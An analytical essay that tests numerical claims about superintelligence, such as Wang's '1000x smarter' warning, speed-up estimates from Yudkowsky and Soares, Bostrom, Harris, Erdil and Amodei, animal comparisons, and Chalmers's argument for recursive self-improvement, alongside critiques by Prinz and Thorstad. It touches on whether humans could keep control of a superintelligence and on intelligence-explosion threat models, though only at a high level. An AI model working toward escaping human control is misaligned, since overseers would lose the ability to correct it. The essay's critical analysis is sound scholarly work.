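Wang posted his warning on X on 22 November 2026. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

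Wang described a machine 1,000 times smarter than humans and doubted that we could control it. He gave no date for such a machine, so this isn't strictly a forecast. His point would be much the same if he had written 100 or 10,000, because people would presumably struggle to control either. The number illustrates a large gap, and it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out estimate.

Wang doesn't seem to have calculated the figure of 1,000. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, and TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* both quote the post at length. The quoted passages contain an argument that AI will soon vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field, but no derivation of 1,000.

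Wang's argument begins with OpenAI's o3 model, which in December 2024 did extremely well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. He says the hardest problems demand more raw intelligence than most engineers or business people need in their daily work. If models could solve them and still couldn't do those people's jobs, they lacked something other than intelligence, which he thought was knowledge of particular fields, context and practical execution. Over the next two years developers made progress on these, and the models became very good at programming and cybersecurity.

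Wang then applied the same reasoning to the Riemann Hypothesis, a much harder problem. Two days before his post, a mathematician had announced a proof that he had found with an AI model. Wang considered the hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has ever devised, and wrote that the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison. He argued that AI research is easier than proving the hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate that research and improve themselves. In his view, they still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to greatly surpass humans in every field.

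Wang ranks problems by difficulty, observes that a model has helped solve the hardest one, and concludes that it can handle the easier ones. Even if every step is right, it follows only that machines will surpass people. No step establishes by how much, so the argument would support a multiple of 2 as well as it supports 1,000.

The ranking is also doubtful because it assumes that a single kind of ability is enough for every field. People who win mathematics competitions do not automatically make good surgeons or diplomats. Mathematics also has an unusual advantage for AI developers because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, whereas a biologist testing a hypothesis still has to wait for cells to grow. Wang partly concedes this by listing experimentation among the remaining gaps, but that description plays down what may be a large part of the work in many sciences.

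Wang's phrase "in every field" raises another difficulty. Son's 10,000 at least leaves open what machines will be 10,000 times better at, but Wang's 1,000 would have to hold in medicine, law, chess and cookery, and in some of these it can't hold on the most obvious measure. If a doctor makes the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time, a machine can be right at most 1.11 times as often. If one counts mistakes instead, a machine that made 1,000 times fewer would be wrong once in 10,000 cases, which is at least possible. So the same machine could be 1.11 times or 1,000 times as good as the doctor, depending on whether one counts successes or failures.

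In the press, Raj simplified the claim further by paraphrasing it as 1,000 times more "capable", leaving out "smarter". A person can be more capable than someone else without being smarter, for example by having a laboratory and a large budget. Similarly, a machine might be 1,000 times more capable than a human mainly because it could run thousands of copies of itself.

### The proof that prompted Wang's post

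The Riemann Hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

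Volunteers checked the proof within a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct. A proof this long might prove something subtly different from what its author claims, or pass only because of a flaw in the checking software. The volunteers therefore used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem is the same as the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Some reports of Wang's post, including Giella's on 23 November, were already out of date when they described the proof as unchecked.

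People are taking longer to understand the proof. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the 4 December announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and said it expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its president told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026). James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof.

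This is strong evidence that AI can contribute to mathematics at a level no human had reached alone. Claude's share of the achievement is harder to determine. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then "outpaced" him with technical advances in areas of mathematics he hadn't mastered. The comparison is therefore between the two of them together and all the mathematicians who had tried before.

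Comparing times shows how easily one can produce an impressive multiple from this result after the fact. The problem stood for 167 years, and Alpöge dates the first steps of the argument to early October 2026, about six weeks before he released it. Dividing 167 years by 45 days gives roughly 1,400, which is close to Wang's 1,000, though Wang didn't make this calculation. But nobody worked on the problem continuously for 167 years, and Alpöge and Claude started with everything earlier mathematicians had discovered. A problem that a human had solved in 1900 would give a much smaller ratio with the same machine.

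### Musk's claim that superintelligence has arrived

Musk went further than Wang in one respect when he wrote on X the same day, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. He also welcomed his readers to the Singularity. In another post he wrote that a SpaceX landing had not used AI, but that the company would use a lot of "SI" (superintelligence) in the future.

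Neither post gives a multiple, or a share of the world's intelligence that belongs to machines. Musk claims only that AI has crossed the threshold, and whether it has depends on the definition. Helping to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might satisfy a definition that requires a machine to beat every human at something important, but not Good's, which requires it to surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Wang considered the same proof and still saw gaps in practical knowledge and experimentation.

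Musk had been equally vague three years earlier, when he warned that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, according to Fortune. That date has passed, but the size of the gap he predicted can't be checked because "vastly" has no agreed minimum.

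## Thinking thousands or millions of times faster

Some writers avoid the word "smarter" and claim only that machines could think faster than people. One estimates 10,000 times faster, the same multiple as Son's, but specifies a unit and shows a calculation. Others estimate a million times or more. The head of one leading AI company estimates 10 to 100 times, based on existing systems.

### The transistor and the neuron

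Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence would kill us all. They explain the figure of 10,000 in the book's online supplement, on a page called *How smart could a superintelligence get?* Transistors, the tiny switches in computer chips, can switch billions of times a second. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. Suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike (the electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires). Then

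10⁹ operations a second ÷ (10² spikes a second × 10³ operations per spike) = 10⁴,

and at that speed, a year of thinking takes about 53 minutes.

Only operations that have to happen one after another count. A chip can use many transistors side by side without taking any longer, so Yudkowsky and Soares allow hundreds of them to represent the state of a single neuron. They consider 1,000 operations in a row very generous, because it means reading the strength of a pulse 1,000 times, with each reading affecting the next. The figure leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron should fire. Scientists don't agree on how much computation that takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 further steps in a row. If it needed 1,000 more, the multiple would fall to 5,000.

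Bostrom's figure is higher. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he writes that neurons operate at a peak speed of about 200 Hz and a modern processor at about 2 GHz, ten million times as fast. He was comparing components and did not claim that a mind made of the faster ones would think ten million times faster.

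In the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the philosopher and neuroscientist Sam Harris (2016) said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine should also think about a million times faster than the people who built it. In a week, he said, it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years.

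| Source | Speed of components compared with neurons | Operations in a row per spike | Speed-up of thinking | A year of thought takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10⁷ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 53 minutes |
| Harris | 10⁶ | 1 (implied) | 10⁶ | 32 seconds |
| Bostrom's components | 10⁷ | 1 (if applied to thinking) | 10⁷ | 3 seconds |

Bostrom and the supplement agree about the hardware, and their figures differ by a factor of 1,000 only because they assume different numbers of operations per spike. Harris chose a lower ratio for the components and made no allowance for extra operations. With Bostrom's ratio, he would have had to assume ten operations per spike to get a million. He didn't explain the source of his figure, but it matches the "say a million" that Good suggested for pulse speed in 1965.

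### What the multiple means

A speed-up factor is a meaningful ratio, unlike a ratio of IQs, because time has a true zero. But the comparison only works if the person and the machine do the same task equally well. A calculator can be given a speed-up factor for multiplication, for example, but not for writing novels, because it can't write them.

Bostrom illustrated speed with an emulation, a copy of a human brain running on a computer. In the passage quoted in Milan (2024), *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. One running a million times as fast does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. These examples are about right. Four hours at 10,000 times normal speed amount to four and a half years of uninterrupted thought, a reasonable time for a thesis. His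 example of a falling teacup is less accurate. He says the fall lasts "several hours" from the faster mind's point of view, but a cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, or about an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times normal speed.

An emulation, by definition, does the same thinking as a brain on different hardware. For any other AI, somebody first has to write a program that thinks as well as a person. A ratio of component speeds, like Kurzweil's ratio of computing power, is not evidence that such a program exists. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and they expect the speed advantage to arrive soon after people work out how to make computers do the right sort of computation.

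### Memory, energy and distance

Even with the right program, switching speed may not determine how fast an AI thinks. The AI researcher Ege Erdil made this objection in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, citing the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The basic operation in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. On the GPU he examined, the fastest such multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that used the chip efficiently took about 100 microseconds.

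A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in order. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. It can serve many users at once in those 20 milliseconds, but it can't start on the next token of a text before finishing the previous one.

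The supplement's calculation uses a guess of 1,000 ticks per spike, which Erdil's figures can replace. On his GPU, one multiplication takes 100 microseconds, or about 141,000 ticks. If it does roughly the job of one round of spikes, the speed-up falls from 10,000-fold to about 100-fold. A layer of a language model is only loosely comparable to a round of spikes, but the result is much closer to how fast these models write.

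In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom expected speed rather than memory to limit a simulation of the brain's neurons. But he was considering how much memory the simulation would need, while Erdil is concerned with how long it takes to get numbers out of memory.

Energy is another constraint. The AI safety site AISafety.info notes that a computer needs a million times the computing power to do the same computation in a millionth of the time. By Erdil's estimate, a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, and an H100 GPU does about as many on 700 watts. Thinking 10,000 times as fast as one person would therefore take 10,000 of these GPUs and 7 megawatts, which a data centre can supply. Thinking a million times as fast would take 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power-station unit. Better chips will reduce these figures, but computers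 may have less room to improve on brains than their clock speeds suggest. The online essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the brain uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy physically possible for signalling through wiring like its own.

Distance makes a millionfold speedup even harder to achieve. Signals travel along nerves at 120 metres a second at most, whereas light travels at 300 million. Bostrom calculated that if a signal must cross a brain and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can't be larger than 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet. He allowed both brains the same 10 milliseconds, though, and for a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster, the equivalent delay is one microsecond. Light can cross 150 metres and return in that time, so the machine could fill a large building. At a million times human speed, its million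 GPUs, producing 700 megawatts of heat, would have to fit within a metre and a half. A design that kept most signals local could relax this limit, but with anything like today's chips, a speedup of 10,000 times is much more plausible than a million.

Dedicated hardware might avoid some of these problems. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that one could give every connection in a model its own circuit, so that no numbers have to be fetched. He estimated that such a machine would run one to two million times as fast as the brain and, for a model with 175 billion connections, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil answered that a single chip with enough circuits for a brain would be so large that the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300 kHz, only 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer proposed dividing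 the work among 10,000 chips connected by optical links, but he thought nobody would build the machine, because slower systems that share their hardware among many users earn more.

Erdil concluded that there is no meaningful sense in which today's models think faster than humans, and recommended comparing total computation instead. That conclusion goes too far, because total computation can be the same for one fast mind as for a thousand slow ones. His figures show that clock speed is a poor guide to how fast existing AI thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about what is physically possible, which his objection doesn't refute. But their claim that 2025 hardware would be enough is true only of the transistors, which nobody has arranged into the machine they describe.

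### How fast today's systems are

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a much smaller range in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and he says in a footnote that AI systems already do, since they can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person reading 250 words a minute would take 60 times as long to read a 500-word page, and a person typing a word a second would take 25 times as long to type one. The real ratio for writing may be higher, because composing a good page takes people longer than typing it.

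Erdil reached a similar answer. He took 50 tokens a second to be about 20 words a second, or 20 times the speed of a fast typist, but he put the computer's advantage in multiplying large whole numbers at ten billion times or more. Speed can also be measured in bits. Researchers at Caltech estimated that human thought proceeds at about 10 bits a second, according to Do the Math's *Spare Capacity*. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 20 five-letter words a second are about 100 bits a second, or ten times the human rate.

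These ratios have not been rising quickly. Amodei wrote that larger models tend to run more slowly and better chips run models faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. Developers could have had much faster models by keeping them small, but they mostly used the better chips to run larger ones. Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives the same range of 10 to 100 times human speed.

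A finished project is a better test of speed than a page of text. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that translating the 535,496 lines of code took 11 days. He estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year, 33 times as long. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes such rewrites as taking about 18 months with luck and sometimes more than two years, which would raise the ratio to between 50 and 66.

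Sumner works for Anthropic, and no human team did the same job for comparison. The project was also unusually suitable, because the old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks. The result is real, however. The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 of the new source files inside a copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices (Willison 2026).

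The ratio of 33 doesn't measure how fast Claude thinks, because Sumner ran up to 64 copies in parallel while the code was being written. Running all 64 around the clock for 11 days would total about 17,000 hours, compared with 8,000 hours for four engineers each working 2,000 hours a year. The comparison is rough because the number of copies surely varied, but most or all of the gain could have come from having more workers running for more hours each day.

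Writing the code was also quicker than getting it to work. The log in Sumner's post shows more than 750,000 new lines within nine hours on the first day, but he says none of the code worked yet. Most of the remaining time was spent getting it to run and pass the tests.

### Experiments run in real time

Bun's tests ran on a computer, but in most sciences the tests involve cells, animals, people or machinery, which don't speed up when somebody thinks faster. This is the main objection to large speed multiples, and Amodei makes it himself. Many experiments also have to happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID took nine months to win approval, and a mind running 10,000 times as fast as ours would experience those months as 7,500 years.

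A formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If waiting takes up a share w of a project and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. With a tenth of the time spent waiting, thinking 100 times faster speeds up the project 9.2 times, and thinking a million times faster speeds it up 10 times. The enormous difference between Amodei's multiple and Harris's has almost disappeared.

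Harris also said that being six months ahead of the competition would mean being at least 500,000 years ahead. But if even 1 per cent of the work consisted of waiting, six months could bring at most 50 years of progress.

Amodei guesses that AI could make the important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. He explains that experiments and equipment involve a fixed delay and have to go through a certain number of rounds. Ten years leave room for those rounds, and AI could run a great many projects in parallel in each round.

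The usual reply is that a better scientist also spends less time waiting. Amodei suggests that AI could design experiments that reveal more in the first round, replace some animal studies with work on cells, and build simulations good enough to reduce the number of trials. All of these would reduce w in the formula. This is a good reply, but it depends on the AI being a better scientist, not only a faster one. Even then, a simulation can't supply facts that nobody has measured, and Amodei doubts that today's particle physicists would do drastically better with superintelligence unless it helped them build a bigger accelerator sooner. In chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.

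A related dispute is about how much real-world experience an AI would need to learn new jobs. The research group Forethought argues that an AI that had become superhuman at AI research could invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, and that people could then gather the necessary data in a few months. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the former AI governance researcher Tom Reed replies that AI research is itself a collection of skills that take real-world experience to learn, so the shortage of data would slow the AI down before it became superhuman at AI research. Even on Forethought's account, gathering the data would take months, which would be thousands of years of thinking time for an AI running at 10,000 times human speed.

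Nobody has a good estimate of w for most fields. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost no one is working out how long a superintelligence would need to develop particular physical technologies.

### Speed and the quality of thought

More thinking time sometimes produces better thinking. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Erdil points out that chess programs on ordinary computers at the time were weaker at normal speed but would have been stronger than Deep Blue given enough time. Chess programs improve with time because they search through possible moves, and a longer search gives better answers.

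Conversely, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity*, mentioned the "farfetched possibility" of building a mind equal to a human's from weaker hardware by letting it run more slowly. Such a mind might take a year to have a thought that takes us a minute, but the thought could be just as good.

For many problems, nobody knows whether more time to think would be enough. Bostrom notes that people can hold only four or five items in working memory, and he suggests that a mind with more room might grasp at once what we can only work out step by step. A person sped up 10,000 times would still have the same limit. They could work through the steps 10,000 times as fast and take notes, which may make up for the limit well in algebra but poorly in writing a symphony.

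Harris used a machine "no smarter" than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT to show what speed alone could do, so his multiple of a million does not depend on any difference in the quality of thought. In the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic complained that Amodei, too, mostly imagines top human ability running up to 100 times faster, and gives no reason why AI should stop improving there. Amodei does expect AI to keep getting smarter, but he thinks other limits, such as the speed of experiments, will increasingly determine how much this matters.

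## Comparisons with mice, snails and insects

Writers who want to describe a difference in the quality of thought, and not only its speed, often use animals instead of numbers. Machines will stand to us, they say, as we stand to mice, snails, beetles or plants. (Son's goldfish is a comparison of the same kind, except that he attached a figure to it.)

### What each comparison claims

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used the term AI++ for AI of far greater than human level. He suggested defining it as AI "at least as far beyond the most intelligent human" as that person is beyond a mouse. Because this is only a definition, Chalmers needed a separate argument that such AI will exist.

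The wording soon changed. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers restated the definition for his critics, leaving out "at least" and comparing the mouse with humans in general. Awret (2012) replaced the mouse with ants in *Introduction*, which presented a journal symposium on the article. If ants are much less intelligent than mice, this raised the threshold, but Awret gave no sign that he meant to raise it. Both seem to have used the animal as a vivid way of saying "very far".

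In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that if AI becomes better than people at designing AI, we may face an intelligence explosion. It could end in machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". Hawking didn't explain why he chose snails.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned readers against imagining a superintelligent AI as a scientific genius among ordinary people. He thought it might be more accurate to imagine an average person beside a beetle or a worm. He meant this as an illustration to correct how readers pictured such an AI, and didn't claim to have measured either gap in intelligence.

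In *Novacene* (2019), James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, predicted electronic beings that would think about 10,000 times faster than we do and see us much as we see plants. He was comparing speed rather than intelligence. To a mind that fast, a person who takes a minute to answer a question would seem to take almost a week.

### Distances without multiples

Apart from Lovelock's, these comparisons share a form. If I stands for a position on some scale of intelligence, they say that

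I(machine) − I(human) ≥ I(human) − I(animal).

Suppose a mouse scores 10 on an invented intelligence scale and a human scores 100. To be as far above humans as humans are above mice, a machine must score at least 190, which is 1.9 times the human score. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves the distances unchanged, but the machine now scores 1,190 to the human's 1,100, which is only about 1.08 times as high. "As we are to mice" therefore doesn't specify how many times more intelligent than a human the machine would be, just as a difference in degrees Celsius doesn't specify how many times warmer one thing is than another.

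But the comparison needs more than a ranking. Suppose a second designer reports the logarithms of the original scores, so that the mouse has 1, the human 2 and the machine 2.28. The order is the same, but the machine is now only 0.28 ahead of the human, who is a full point ahead of the mouse. To qualify as AI++ on this scale, the machine would need a score of 3, which is 1,000 on the original scale. We therefore can't say whether the machine is AI++ without deciding which scale has the right distances.

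If the scale has a true zero and no animal scores below it, a human's lead over any animal can be no larger than the human's own score. A machine with twice the human score would therefore satisfy the claims of Chalmers, Hawking and Bostrom. If a human scores 100, replacing a mouse at 10 with a snail at 1 raises the threshold only from 190 to 199. All three writers presumably meant more than a doubling. If they meant that the ratios should match, the thresholds become 1,000 for the mouse and 10,000 for the snail, but that requires a ratio scale, which nobody has for intelligence.

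The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci raised the problem of measurement when he heard Chalmers speak. In a piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that telling AI++ apart from lesser AI requires a quantitative measure, and that Chalmers had dismissed the point. He is right about AI++ but wrong about AI+ (Chalmers's term for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human), which requires only a ranking.

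Others doubt that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and argue that any single linear measure of general intelligence would be arbitrary. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity, but point out that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. That is a fair reply to anyone who denies that machines could surpass us, but it doesn't justify the comparison with mice. A machine could outperform us at nearly everything without there being any fact about whether its lead over us equals our lead over mice.

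### How far away a mouse is

In his 2010 article, Chalmers considered requiring superintelligence to have a fixed multiple of human intelligence, "100 times, say". He added that the measure would have to be one on which this multiple amounted to superintelligence.

Chalmers used IQ in his reply to the symposium. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that rising test scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ without help from machines. Chalmers answered that scores rising three points a decade would add perhaps 90 points in 300 years, which he thought would reach AI+ at best. So a mouse must be more than 90 IQ points below us, if IQ points are meaningful over so wide a range.

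Chalmers also imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years contain 158 million seconds, so this being would work at tens of billions of times the rate of one genius. Chalmers judged the gap between it and us to be at least as large as that between a human and a dog, "if not human:mouse". A hundredfold gain in intelligence might thus create a larger gap than a gain of tens of billions in speed and numbers. These are different quantities, so the comparisons don't contradict each other, but nobody could convert one quantity into the other. In 2010 Chalmers had excluded speed from intelligence, and in the reply he conceded that the boundary between them isn't easy to draw.

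### The argument for AI++

Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; if there is AI, there will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines would be a defeater.

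He supported the first premise mainly by arguing that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second step, which Chalmers called the extension premise, depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods of making intelligent beings are hard to improve in ways that produce greater intelligence. Chalmers noted that better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies, and that beyond a certain point a more faithful emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. With programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, developers can usually improve the program, the learning method or the selection process. He thought that people would either reach AI by a method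 that can be improved in this way or soon find one with AI's help.

The amplification premise is a precise version of Good's idea of machines designing better machines. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. AI₁ is also better than AI₀ at designing machines, so it can build an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and so on. Because each step adds at least δ, enough steps will reach any level of intelligence, including AI++.

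The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This assumption requires a scale on which ratios of intelligence are meaningful, while the argument's conclusion, the comparison with mice, requires only meaningful distances. Chalmers recognized part of this problem, admitting that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asked for a measure that fits our intuitions.

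He also offered a version that doesn't mention intelligence. Let G be an ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, and let H be an ability we care about, such as a kind of reasoning. If G grows without limit and large enough gains in G always bring gains in H, then H will grow too. A hundredfold increase in H might require a thousandfold increase in G. This avoids disputes about general intelligence, but someone still has to show that gains in G lead to further gains in G and that H increases as a result.

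### Ten per cent a generation

Chalmers illustrated runaway growth with a machine that spends two years of its own time building a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The successor takes one calendar year to build the next machine, which takes six months to build another. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. He accepted that the laws of physics rule this out, but thought the process might still go far beyond human capacity before it stopped.

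The size of the gap depends on the 10 per cent increase per generation, and the speed-up affects only how soon it is reached. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which passes double after 8 generations and 100 times after 49. These levels correspond to the two readings of "beyond" in the mouse comparison, if an equal distance means a doubling and an equal ratio means Chalmers's factor of 100. The ratio reading therefore requires about six times as many generations.

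Chalmers himself described what happens if returns diminish. A gain of 10 per cent might allow only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The result is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214.

Intelligence never rises more than 21.4 per cent above its starting point, however many generations follow. Almost all of this gain comes in the first four generations. If the starting point were the most intelligent human, the process would produce AI+ but never come near AI++.

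Halving is a severe assumption, and milder ones give very different results.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | After 49 | After 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the current level | 2.6 | 107 | 13,781 | None |
| 10% at first, each gain 2% smaller than the last | 2.4 | 21 | 68 | 131 |
| A tenth of the starting level | 2.0 | 5.9 | 11 | None |
| 10% at first, each gain half the last | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

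In the second row the gains go from 10 per cent to 9.8, then 9.6, a decline that would be hard to notice over the first few generations. Yet it lowers the result after 100 generations from nearly 14,000 times to 68. If each gain were 3 per cent smaller than the last, the ceiling would be 26 times, so the process would never reach 100. In the third row the percentage gains also shrink forever, but there is no ceiling, and the process reaches 100 times after 990 generations. So diminishing returns imply a limit only if they diminish fast enough, and a few generations of data would hardly settle whether they do.

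The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each step to be at least δ, which excludes such a series. That is correct as a matter of logic, but it only moves the question to whether machines could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers agreed that his case might turn on this and regretted that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. (By Awret's account one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, did argue that increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design.)

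Chalmers gave three reasons for optimism. First, small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, for example, while an average person created nothing of importance. Second, intelligent designers don't have to improve a system in small steps, because they can spot a promising design quite different from the current one and go straight to it. Third, it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible level of intelligence. This last point is a persuasive reason to think intelligence can exceed ours, but it gives little reason to think the gap could be as large as the one between us and mice.

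### Prinz on simulated worlds

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". He wrote that if the reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist.

Chalmers reports that Prinz reached this conclusion through Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings could run huge numbers of simulated worlds, so there would be many more simulated people than unsimulated ones. If a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened, and we are probably living in a simulation created by such beings. Prinz added that our creators would probably destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them.

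Chalmers was sympathetic to the simulation argument but doubted that the creators of a simulated world would end it. He thought superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations at once, leave most of them unobserved and collect statistics at the end, much as scientists leave programs running overnight. A world nobody is watching poses little danger to its creators, so they would have little reason to end it. Prinz also mentioned ordinary disasters such as disease and war, and Chalmers answered that his own conclusion holds only in the absence of defeaters.

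Chalmers has the stronger argument, partly because he limits his conclusion carefully. Even if Prinz were right, he would have shown only that something will prevent us from building AI++. Minds that far above ours could still be possible, and Prinz's scenario assumes that they exist and are running our world.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad made a more damaging criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but argues that no one has given good reasons to expect the growth that would have to follow. He treats the mouse comparison as an example of machines "several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". This is the ratio reading, except that it uses an average person instead of the most intelligent one. Chalmers's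 remark about 100 times suggests this reading, but on the distance reading the required growth could be much smaller.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. His second is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by spending much more on research, as each unit of research came to achieve an eighteenth of what it once had. He argues that better researchers don't remove this problem, since any sensible search uses up the easy discoveries first.

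Thorstad's 2022 working paper of the same title gives three more reasons. A single step that resists improvement can hold up the whole process, as in Amdahl's law. Growth also runs into physical limits, and the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, but Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

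For that last reason he cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means expected results of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. So when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that improves exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. They are still a poor measure of intelligence, because a program that beats a grandmaster 1,000 times for every loss isn't 1,000 times as intelligent. Both sides are arguing about how fast intelligence grows without a scale to measure it on.

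Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example doesn't depend on any scale. Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so his success can't show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Many of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, which suggests that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily bring greater design ability. And the machines Turing designed couldn't design anything. Thorstad's criticism seems right, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with little support beyond intuition.

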